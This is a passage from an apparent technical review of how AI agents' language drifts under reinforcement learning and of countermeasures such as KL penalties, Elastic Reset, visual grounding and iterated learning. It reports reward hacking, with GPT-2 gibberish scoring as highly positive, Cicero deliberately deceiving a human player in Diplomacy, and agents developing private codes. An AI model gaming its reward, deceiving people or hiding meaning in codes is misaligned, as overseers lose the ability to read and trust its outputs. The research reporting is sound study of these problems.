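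Lazaridou and colleagues tested such a penalty in their image game. They penalized the speaker for diverging from its own pretrained version, a captioning model that receives the target picture. By the automatic measures, the penalty removed most of the drift. It raised the average log probability of a message from −442 to −11.75 and the word overlap with human captions from 0.33 to 0.70, close to the original captioning model's −8.63 and 0.73. A typical message changed from "it is camping camping" to "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but uses the wrong preposition.

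People benefited less. With the penalty, they chose the right picture 69 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent without it but below the 78 per cent they had achieved with the captioning model before any task training. Task training with the penalty therefore lowered people's accuracy by 9 points, while raising that of the speaker's training partner by 2 points, to 79 per cent. With 400 human choices for each speaker, a 9-point difference is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

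The fixed listener usually predicted human success well, but its scores did not show this decline. They rose from 73 per cent with the original captions to 77 per cent with the penalised speaker. People may have struggled partly because the anchor never received the other picture, so the penalty could not distinguish a caption that identifies the target from one that fits both pictures. Small errors like the one about the tent probably contributed too. A stronger penalty would have moved the speaker back towards 78 per cent, but the captioning model had already reached that figure without any task training.

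### From GPT-2 to Elastic Reset

The penalty became a standard part of training large language models through work at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one test, the model continued passages from novels, and an automatic classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment. Without the penalty, the model gave three quite different passages the same continuation: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97 per cent positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus only made the gibberish more varied.

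Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with the penalty and a reward learned from 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 per cent for vivid description. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked raters to judge only style. The penalty also kept the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward was accurate.

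Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the anchor, so for these tasks $\beta$ was adjusted during training. It was raised when the divergence was above a target and lowered when it was below, by at most 2 per cent at a time. For positive sentiment the target was 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that distance, a continuation written by the trained model is typically about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. Spread over 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, which leaves room for a clear change of style without broken grammar.

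A programming error showed that the penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward makes no sense. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore stayed close to natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest human ratings. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent.

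Later researchers doubted that the penalty does more than slow a model's drift away from the pretrained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that the penalty adds little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. At the same divergence, models trained with a penalty scored higher on the learned reward, but not on the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

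This doubt was one motive for Elastic Reset, a method that Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. Instead of relying on a penalty for distance, the method periodically moves the model back. It keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the model's parameters $\theta$, which starts at the pretrained values $\theta_0$. After every training step, it updates the average:

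$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$$

Every $n$ steps, Elastic Reset replaces the model's weights with their exponential moving average ($\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta$), then resets the average to the pretrained weights ($\bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0$). Resetting the model directly to the pretrained weights would erase most of what the agent had learned about the task.

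The first test used the translation game, with larger networks than in 2019, five runs per method and 50,000 updates per run. Elastic Reset used $\eta = 0.99$, a reset every 23,000 updates and a very small KL penalty of 0.001.

| Training of the speaker | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the listener learned) | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Task reward | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Task reward with KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
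| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept the speaker's English at its original level and gave up only 0.3 points of German. The ordinary KL penalty recovered about 1 of the nearly 7 points of English lost during task training. But this is not quite a fair test of KL penalties in general, because this one anchored the speaker to a language model that was trained only on English text and never received the French. Elastic Reset restores the parameters of a complete translator.

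It is also unclear how much the return to the pretrained model contributes. With $\eta = 0.99$, parameter values more than 500 updates old make up less than 1 per cent of the average, so after 23,000 updates the average should contain almost nothing of the original translator. Some of the benefit may come from the averaging, which cancels out random parameter changes. This would fit the view that much drift is accumulated noise.

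Elastic Reset's advantage was smaller on two tests with a single language model and no partner. In the first, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 completed film reviews and earned a reward for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, against 0.596 with a KL penalty of 0.1. Perplexity on real reviews was 33.32 and 33.45 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. Elastic Reset with no KL penalty did about as well as the best ordinary training with one.

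In the second experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer technical questions. Both the ordinary method and Elastic Reset included a KL penalty of 0.02. The share of programming problems that the model solved at the first attempt still fell from 11.0 to 7.8 per cent with the ordinary method, but stayed at 11.0 with Elastic Reset. This test measured programming skill rather than readability, but it is another case in which a penalty failed to preserve what the model had learned. The main drawback of Elastic Reset is that somebody has to choose when to reset, which the researchers did by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

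### Current recipes that drop the penalty

Many researchers see a weaker case for a penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits it. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. It argues that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model that learns to write long reasoning traces can move a long way from its starting point, so the restriction is "not necessary". But this does not show that all of the movement is useful.

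The trained model scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while a separate run with standard GRPO scored 30 per cent. The breakdown of this difference lists five other changes and gives no separate figure for removing the penalty. The researchers found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The earlier method gave each answer the same total weight in an update, so bad passages in long answers had too little effect. To address this, the researchers gave every token the same weight.

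Later recipes have also dropped the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) cites DAPO's example in removing it, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective as its default, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also omits the KL term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the two graphics processors available did not have enough memory for both the model and its anchor.

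An answer checker also removes one of the original reasons for the penalty. A reward learned from human comparisons is reliable only for text similar to what the raters saw, so a model that produces very different text can exploit the reward's errors. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well no matter how strange the preceding reasoning is. The penalty is therefore less necessary for keeping the reward accurate, though it is still as necessary for keeping the reasoning readable.

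In theory, even a tiny penalty should help keep language readable. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal model approaches the pretrained model's distribution over traces that end in a correct answer as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks. If the pretrained model solves a problem one time in four, the optimal model's divergence from it approaches only $\ln 4$, about 1.4 nats, for the whole trace.

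Hard problems are where the penalty costs accuracy. If the pretrained model solves a problem with probability $p$, the formula for the optimum gives odds of success of

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is one in four and $\beta = 0.1$, success is almost certain. If $p$ is instead one in a million, the best model under the same penalty succeeds only about 2 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ has to fall to 0.05 before success is almost certain. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the penalty keeps a model from learning correct solutions that the anchor rarely produces.

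### Current recipes that keep it

Other recent recipes keep the penalty, and one does so expressly to protect language. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, uses it to prevent "language degradation, format drift" and outputs that exploit the reward. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, sets $\beta$ to 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *TEMPO* (2026) uses 0.05, after the model's outputs collapsed into a narrow range in early experiments. It exempts fixed elements of the output format, such as field names, from the penalty.

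*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the penalty in a setting with no answer key, where the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A model could earn this reward by always giving the same answer. The paper applies the penalty only to the reasoning, and proves that if a model distorts a constant share of the words in its reasoning, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length.

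The penalty is much better at preventing a general decline in the language than at preventing one word from acquiring a new meaning. If each of 1,000 words in a trace adds 0.1 to the divergence, the total is 100, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the deduction is 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. A single odd word to which the anchor gives a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9, for a deduction of only 0.07. Even the protection against general decline depends on how the program computes the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* averages the divergence over the length of the text, which would reduce the deduction for the 1,000-word trace from 1 to 0.001.

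Some penalties with the same name don't use a fixed reference model. In experiments that train models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures divergence from a recent snapshot of the model being trained. Removing this penalty made one baseline method collapse when rewards were rare. Such a penalty limits how much the model changes in each round of training, but many small changes can still add up to a large shift from its original language.

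Direct comparisons suggest that the penalty slows early learning but helps preserve older skills. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, with and without the penalty. The model without it learned mathematical reasoning faster, but its performance later began to fall while the other's kept rising. The model with the penalty also did consistently better on general tests. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) made the penalty weaker where the pretrained model's prediction of the next token was less certain. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems, the only task tested. In prose, it might preserve predictable grammar while leaving the choice of content freer.

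None of these comparisons measured whether a reader could follow the reasoning. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using another model as the reader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and measured how well a frozen copy of the original could predict its reasoning. During training, the model and the copy took turns writing each solution. The trained model did about as well on its own as one trained in the ordinary way, and the copy could predict its reasoning more easily. Ordinary training with an explicit penalty for moving away from the copy did not achieve the same combination of ability and legibility. Jiao and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the gains from RLVR come from the words where the trained model differs most from the original. If so, a penalty that treats all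 differences from the original alike will suppress some useful changes along with the drift.

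## Can images or a frozen language model hold meaning in place?

Images can stop the names of visible things from shifting, and a frozen language model can keep sentences fluent. Neither reliably stops an agent and its partner from giving a true sentence a private meaning.

### Scoring messages against pictures

With visual grounding, the speaker's reward includes a score for how well a message matches an image of what it is about. Lee and colleagues added such a score to their translation game, where every caption belonged to a photograph. With the language-model reward included, the speaker's full reward was

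$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid m)$$

Here $m$ is the English message. The first two terms are the task reward and the reward for likely English. The third rewards messages from which an image-retrieval model can identify the right photograph. The two $\beta$s are weights.

The retrieval model turns each photograph and each sentence into a list of numbers. It was trained on human captions to produce similar lists for a photograph and a sentence that match. If the speaker starts to call a toddler a "punk", the listener can learn the new meaning, so the task reward recovers. But the retrieval model does not adapt to the speaker, so "punk" should remain a poor match for a photograph of a toddler.

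| Speaker's reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task, Wikipedia language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task and caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task, caption language model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Images alone did little to help the English BLEU score, which was 27.18 before task training. A jumble of the right nouns can match a photograph about as well as a sentence can, but BLEU mostly measures wording and word order.

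Adding images to a language-model reward raised English BLEU by about 2 points with a language model trained on Wikipedia and by just over 1 point with each of three others. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but they were statistically significant in all four cases when Lee and colleagues compared individual sentences from the median runs. Replacing the Wikipedia model with one trained on captions helped more than adding images did. The retrieval model was also trained on captions, so some of its benefit may come from having learned how people write them.

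BLEU probably understates what the images contributed, because a wrong noun lowers the score no more than a wrong preposition. Lee and colleagues also measured the share of adjectives in human translations that the speaker reproduced. It was 32 per cent with the task reward alone, 21 per cent with the language-model reward added, and 33 per cent with images as well. For verbs, images raised the share from 18 to 26 per cent. This test used transcripts of TED talks, so the benefit extended to sentences without photographs. In the caption about the old man, the jacket was black again in both English and German.

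Agents trained with the language-model reward alone still made some substitutions, such as "punk" for "child". Lee and colleagues saw none when they added images, but they do not report a systematic count, so this is weaker evidence than the BLEU scores.

The method requires an image for each training situation and a retrieval model that can interpret it. It works only for content that a picture can show. In Facebook's negotiation game, a photograph of two hats and a ball would not show who was offering them to whom. A caption like "Mike has a hat" would also score well unless the retrieval model had to tell the target image from the one beside it.

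Observable events can replace images for some other kinds of content. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* tests whether agents apply a term to the same events. In a simulation with two agents and six colour terms, disagreement on approved terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent after one agent's usage changed. Retesting removed the affected term and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but left the agents with fewer words. In a content-moderation test with fine-tuned language models, using only approved terms cut disagreement by 51 per cent. This approach removes words after they drift, whereas visual grounding tries to prevent the drift.

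### Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues protected their speaker's English by freezing its captioning model before task training. The frozen model generated 20 captions from each target picture alone. A small additional network, the reranker, then used both pictures to choose which caption to send. The task reward changed only the reranker.

They tried two designs. The product-of-experts reranker gives caption $s$ a probability proportional to

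$$p_{\text{task}}(s \mid \text{target, other picture}) \times p_{\text{cap}}(s \mid \text{target})^{\lambda}$$

$p_{\text{cap}}$ is the frozen model's probability for the caption, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 captions add up to 1. The reranker computes $p_{\text{task}}$ by merging the two pictures into one list of numbers and learning which captions go with it. If $\lambda$ is 0, the frozen model's probabilities don't affect the choice among the 20 captions.

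The noisy-channel reranker instead uses

$$p(\text{target} \mid s, \text{both pictures}) \times p_{\text{cap}}(s \mid \text{target})$$

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading $s$. The reranker computes it by comparing the caption with each picture separately.

Suppose Mike and Jenny sit on the ground in both pictures, but Jenny wears a funny hat only in the target. With invented numbers, three of the 20 candidates might score as follows, with the other 17 scoring lower than the best of them:

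| Candidate | Frozen model's probability | Estimated chance that the listener picks the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike and Jenny are sitting on the ground | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| Jenny is wearing a funny hat | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| The owl is wearing a hat | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The caption about Jenny's hat has the highest score, even though the frozen model assigns it a lower probability than the first caption. The caption about the owl might also lead a listener to the target, but it is false, and its low probability under the frozen model keeps its score down.

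People chose the right picture 86 per cent of the time with the noisy-channel reranker and 78 per cent with plain captioning. The product-of-experts reranker reached 81 per cent with $\lambda = 0$ and 78 per cent with $\lambda = 1$, neither a significant improvement.

Freezing the captioning model did not prevent co-adaptation. With the product-of-experts reranker, the training partner scored 92 per cent with $\lambda = 0$ and 91 per cent with $\lambda = 1$, well above people's scores. With the noisy-channel reranker, the partner scored 83 per cent, slightly below people. The rerankers' designs plausibly explain the difference. A reranker that merges the two pictures can learn an arbitrary rule, such as sending a caption about the tent whenever the target is the darker picture. The noisy-channel design favours captions that fit the target better than the other picture, which is closer to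 how a person would read them.

The product-of-experts reranker with $\lambda = 0$ produced the sentence "the tent is in the tree", so even a speaker with a frozen language model can misuse a word. The speaker picks from 20 candidates written by the frozen model, so it can send a given caption at most 20 times as often as the model would write it. A piece of gibberish that the model writes once in a billion captions will therefore remain extremely rare. But a false caption that the model writes 5 per cent of the time will be among the candidates in 64 per cent of games, and the reranker can choose it in all of them.

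The same restriction can keep the speaker from saying what it needs to. If the frozen model writes a useful caption once in 100 attempts, a set of 20 candidates will lack it 82 per cent of the time. If the model never writes it, no reward can teach the speaker to use it. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave the rerankers human captions to choose from, all of them true, people's success rose to 88 per cent with the noisy channel and 93 per cent with the product of experts.

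Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not suit the situation. This is less of a problem with current models, because a prompt can describe the situation and the goal.

### Cicero's plans and messages

Meta separated planning from wording on a much larger scale in Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private pairs, then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) cite the uninterpretable language of earlier self-play agents as one of the problems they had to avoid. Two of them, Lewis and Jacob, had worked on those earlier experiments.

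Cicero's dialogue model learned only by imitation and was never trained with a reward for winning. The 2.7-billion-parameter network was pretrained on internet text, then trained to predict messages from 40,408 online games between people, which contained about 12.9 million messages.

The strategic part, which estimates the value of positions and predicts moves, learned through reinforcement learning in self-play. It exchanged no messages, so it had no language that could drift, but its moves could still have drifted from human conventions. The same researchers had found that a self-play agent could be superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy without dialogue, yet play badly with several human players. They therefore penalised the strategic part for moving too far from a model of human play.

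An intent, which is a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient, connects the two parts. To teach the dialogue model what intents mean, the researchers had to attach one to every human message in its training data. A separate model used the conversation through that message to predict what both players would do if they stopped talking there. The researchers trained this model on turns in which the players seemed to have been truthful, so that its predictions would reflect the message's content. The dialogue model then learned to predict each human message from its intent, the conversation and the state of the game.

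During play, the planner supplies the intent. If the plan is for England to move an army from Edinburgh to Belgium with French help, the dialogue model might send France the message "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" The model learned from human messages which words go with which intents, so it should express a plan to attack Belgium in the words people use. Diplomacy experts judged 93 per cent of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents.

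Strategy also had some influence on which messages Cicero sent. When the likely effects of possible messages differed enough, Cicero compared eight messages, discarded the three with the lowest expected value and chose one of the rest at random. This resembles reranking, but Cicero estimated the effects with a model based on human play instead of a partner that was learning alongside it.

Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and no message during a game suggested that anyone had recognised it as a program. Its English was good enough to play with people, although some messages contradicted its plans or the state of the game. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not train a version of the dialogue model on the task reward, so the experiment does not measure how much drift the separation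 prevented.

A high score is also weak evidence of good communication. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games with people and concluded that Cicero's success relied on strategy (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024).

Separating planning from wording did not make Cicero honest either. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. Cicero convinced England that it would protect the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. This deception did not involve language drift, because it worked only if England took the words in their ordinary sense.

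### Prompted models as message writers

More recent systems often use a general language model to write messages and leave its parameters unchanged. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent for the hidden-role game Avalon that estimates which players are secretly working against the group. GRAIL's learned component was trained on more than 100,000 records of moves and votes from past games, without any dialogue. A prompted language model interprets the conversation and writes GRAIL's messages. In a study with human players, the agent won 67 per cent of its games.

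In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a frozen language model suggests four kinds of conversational move from a fixed list, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks one. A language model then writes the message. The reward can therefore change the system's strategy but not the vocabulary of the model that writes the message. The system succeeded in more than 94 per cent of conversations on tests of bargaining, emotional support and tutoring. However, language models played the users and supplied the rewards, so these scores are weak evidence of how well people would understand the messages.

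In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) put everything their system learned into written instructions. Their language model moderates group discussions using 53 rules that it drafted and revised after reading earlier conversations and participants' feedback. The researchers tested it in 462 live three-person conversations. Compared with earlier groups whose moderator followed instructions written by experts, participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. Developers can read the rules to see what the system has learned, which they cannot do with a change in parameters.

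These three systems show that agents can improve at a task while the message writer stays frozen. None was compared with a version whose writer learned from the task reward, so they don't show how much drift freezing the writer avoids.

Freezing a model's parameters also does not fix the meanings of its words if the task reward can change its prompt. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had one model describe four-letter strings to another in 12-symbol messages that used only two symbols. After each batch of games, an automatic optimiser could rewrite each model's prompt based on its results. The pairs developed shared codes. In one code, "ggm" stood for z and "mgm" for j. The codes also worked for strings the models had not seen in training, even without a record of earlier games.

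The symbols had no human meaning to lose, so this was not language drift, but the same process could presumably write a private meaning for an English word into both prompts. Memory can have a similar effect. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) reports that conventions between language-model agents shifted late in a game and accuracy fell. It suggests telling the sender to treat established meanings as permanent, but does not test this. Codes stored in prompts are easier to inspect than codes stored in parameters. In Anand and colleagues' successful runs, the optimised prompts spelled out the code in plain text.

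## Does repeated relearning from examples prevent drift?

Researchers have studied relearning most in the small translation game, where it kept an agent's English close to its starting quality while the agent got much better at the task. The method repeatedly interrupts task training to have the agent imitate examples written by people or by a recent copy of the agent. Relearning has to continue as long as task training does, and there is little evidence that it stops two agents from developing private meanings.

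### Languages that pass from learner to learner

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. In iterated learning, each person learns a behaviour from someone who learned it in the same way. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes an experiment with made-up words for 27 moving pictures (three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion). The first participant studied random words for some of the pictures, then had to name all of them. The next participant studied some of those answers, and so on. By the tenth participant in one chain, the words had a regular structure. "Ne-" meant black and "la-" blue, "-ho-" meant a circle and "-ki-" a triangle, and "-plo" meant bouncing, so a bouncing black circle was "nehoplo".

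The cause is the learning bottleneck, meaning that each learner has to reconstruct the whole language from a limited sample. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains that an arbitrary word survives only if every learner happens to see it, whereas learners can work out a regular word from others like it. If each of the 27 pictures has an even chance of being in the sample, an arbitrary word has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in ten samples in a row. The prefix for black occurs in nine words, so a learner has only a 1 in 512 chance of seeing no example of it. Irregular words can survive if they are common enough, as English verbs like "be" and "go" have.

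A bottleneck might therefore filter out the oddities that task training introduces into an agent's English. But it favours whatever is easy to learn, which need not be the original language. Kirby and colleagues describe a proof by Griffiths and Kalish about chains of ideal learners who share the same initial expectations and choose among languages according to how probable each one seems. Eventually, the languages in such a chain reflect only those expectations and keep no trace of the first language. To preserve English, researchers have to keep supplying human sentences or make sure each new learner already knows English.

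### Going back to human sentences

Supervised self-play (S2P) takes the first approach, mixing task training with imitation of human-language data, as Facebook had done with its negotiating agents in 2017. In *Seeded self-play for language learning*, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019) alternated the two so that agents learned a game without forgetting a small set of examples. Their main aim was to reduce the amount of data needed. An agent that had practised with partners trained this way needed about 20 examples to learn a new artificial language, compared with 150 for an agent with no practice.

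Instead of alternating, a program can add the two objectives together at every step:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Training minimises $L$. The first term falls as the agents do better at the task, and the second falls as the model gives human sentences a higher probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much imitation matters.

Lu and colleagues point out that the imitation term is closely related to a KL penalty, but with human language first. If $Q$ is the distribution of human sentences and $\pi$ is the model,

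$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim Q}[-\log \pi(m)] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi)$$

and training cannot change $H(Q)$, the entropy of the human data. The order makes a practical difference. Suppose a speaker starts to write one particular piece of gibberish 10 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps to human proportions. The imitation loss rises by only $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11, no matter how strange the gibberish is. If an anchor model gives that gibberish a probability of one in a billion, the divergence in a KL penalty is about 1.75. Imitation is thus better at preserving the ability to write human sentences than at discouraging new inventions.

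Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, gave S2P its current name and compared schedules for it. They judged each schedule by how well the trained listener understood a partner that used the target language, so their results show whether the listener kept its English, but not directly whether the speaker did.

Agents did better when imitation came first. In a game with ten photographs and 10,000 human examples, listeners did best when the agents studied all the examples before any self-play. The reason is clearer in a simpler game with one property and ten values. Agents that learned the correct words for some values before playing found unused words for the rest. Agents that invented a code first did not recover properly. If their code used word 5 for red, a later lesson could teach them that word 1 meant red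 without making them give up word 5. They then had two words for red and had lost the earlier meaning of word 1.

Imitation also has to continue during self-play. In the photograph game, agents that imitated the examples once and then only played did much worse than agents that kept returning to them. A round of play usually lowered the listener's accuracy with English, and the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. The schedule mattered less. Choosing between play and imitation at random worked about as well as a fixed alternation, and freezing the speaker helped slightly.

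Lazaridou and colleagues tested a similar method on speakers, with less encouraging results. They trained speakers to caption pictures and play an image game at the same time, with an imitation weight of either 0.1 or 1.

| Speaker, on difficult pairs | Log probability of message | Training partner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captioning, then task reward | −442.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
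| Captioning, then task reward with KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Both at once, imitation weight 0.1 | −18.08 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Both at once, imitation weight 1 | −10.68 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Imitation prevented the collapse in fluency. A typical message was "mike is jenny on the the tent" with the lower imitation weight and "mike is sitting on the ground" with the higher one. But people understood the more fluent speaker no better, and both speakers did worse with people than one that had never played the game. The training partner outscored people by 21 to 23 points, slightly more than the 20-point gap after training on the task reward without imitation during the game.

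As with the KL penalty, much of this is probably because people wrote the captions without considering the other picture. The speaker could learn which true caption would distinguish the two pictures only from the task reward, which depended on a partner that was also learning.

### Learning from a copy that has practised

Seeded iterated learning (SIL), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses no human sentences after pretraining. It treats the current speaker and listener as students and repeats the following steps:

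1. Copy both students. The copies become the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for $k_1$ steps, during which their language may start to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many situations, always taking the most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages for $k_2$ steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task for $k_2'$ steps, so that it adjusts to the speaker's new habits.

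The next round starts with copies of the updated students. A student speaker receives no direct task reward and learns about the task only from its teacher's messages. Every student begins with the English and task skills it had at the end of the previous round, whereas each new learner in the experiments with human participants started without knowing the language. Lu and colleagues also tried starting each student from the original pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped rising.

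The limit on imitation acts as the bottleneck. Consider a situation that makes up a share $f$ of the examples, and suppose the teacher has switched to a new wording for it. Let $p$ be the probability that the student uses the new wording, and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a simple model with a separate parameter for this choice and step size $\eta$, each imitation step changes $z$ by

$$\Delta z = \eta f (1-p)$$

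With $\eta = 0.05$, 200 steps and a student that starts at $p = 0.05$, a wording that appears in half the examples rises to about 62 per cent and becomes the student's usual choice. One that appears in 1 per cent of the examples rises only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. After 20,000 steps, the rare wording would also become the usual choice, at about 84 per cent. If training stops early, the student therefore learns changes that recur across many examples but not most of the rare ones. A real network shares parameters between wordings, so it also learns regular patterns faster than isolated exceptions.

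Taking the teacher's most probable word also filters out less likely alternatives. If the teacher would write "child" 60 per cent of the time and "punk" 40 per cent, all the examples contain "child". SIL can therefore remove a habit while it is still the less likely choice, but if "punk" becomes more likely, every example will contain it, which may reinforce the habit.

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL in their toy language, where the language and task scores both started at about 65 per cent. With $k_1 = 1000$ and $k_2 = k_2' = 400$, SIL finished with clearly higher language and task scores on new objects than S2P or training on the task reward alone. Agents trained with each of the three methods solved the training objects perfectly, so the methods differed in how well the agents generalised. S2P's language score became unstable near the end, possibly because the agents had overfitted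 to the ten labelled objects they kept training on.

If the teachers trained for too few steps ($k_1$), imitation began before they had learned much, and if they trained for too many, they had already drifted. With too few imitation steps ($k_2$), students didn't pick up what the teachers had learned. Surprisingly, a very large $k_2$ did no harm as long as students saw only the teacher's most probable words. When Lu and colleagues had students copy the teacher's full probabilities instead, longer imitation lowered the language score, as the bottleneck explanation predicts.

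They then ran the translation game with $k_1 = 4000$, $k_2 = 200$ and $k_2' = 300$. The table gives averages over five runs, each measured when its German score was highest. "Right image" is how often a separate program, given the English message, picked the matching photograph out of 20.

| Training of the speaker | German BLEU | English BLEU | Perplexity of English | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
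| None, before the listener learned | 15.68 | 29.39 | 12 | 21.9% |
| None (only the listener learned) | 22.02 | 29.39 | 12 | 21.9% |
| Task reward | 27.11 | 14.50 | 206 | 9.7% |
| S2P, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 57 | 13.6% |
| S2P, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 13 | 23.7% |
| S2P, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 12 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 9 | 21.7% |

SIL had the best German score and kept English BLEU at its original level. S2P with $\alpha = 1$ came within a point of SIL on German and did slightly better than SIL on English BLEU and finding the image. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 improved the English a little more but lowered the German score by nearly 3 points. SIL's main advantage was avoiding most of this trade-off, though S2P gave similar results with a well-chosen $\alpha$.

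SIL also made the English more predictable, with lower perplexity than the pretrained speaker's. After most imitation phases, an outside language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's, which supports the idea that imitation filters out irregular language. The messages did not become more accurate, as measured by the image score.

When human raters could read the French original, they preferred both SIL and S2P to the pretrained speaker 60 per cent of the time. Without the French, they preferred the pretrained speaker to SIL 59 per cent of the time and to S2P 69 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues consider their sample too small to rank the three, but all three clearly beat the speaker trained on the task reward alone.

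Both methods had trouble with unusual captions. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the SIL speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". For a man cooking burgers, it wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". The repeated "data" suggests that a nonsense pattern can survive relearning. The S2P speaker repeated a different filler, describing the climber as "a kind of a kind of a kind". The pretrained speaker had also mistranslated both captions, so relearning did not create the difficulty.

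### Combining the two methods

A few months later, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained agents in the translation game for longer and found a weakness in each method. With S2P, English BLEU held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed in repeated runs. The table above would not show this, because it reports each run at the point where its German score was best. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse or sometimes prevented it, but made the German translations worse.

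SIL did not collapse, but its speaker assigned a lower probability to human translations than the S2P speaker did. Its output looked fluent, but it had become a poorer model of how people would translate the same captions.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), adds human sentences to the teachers' training and leaves the students' training unchanged:

$$L_{\text{teacher}} = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{human data}} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher's messages}}$$

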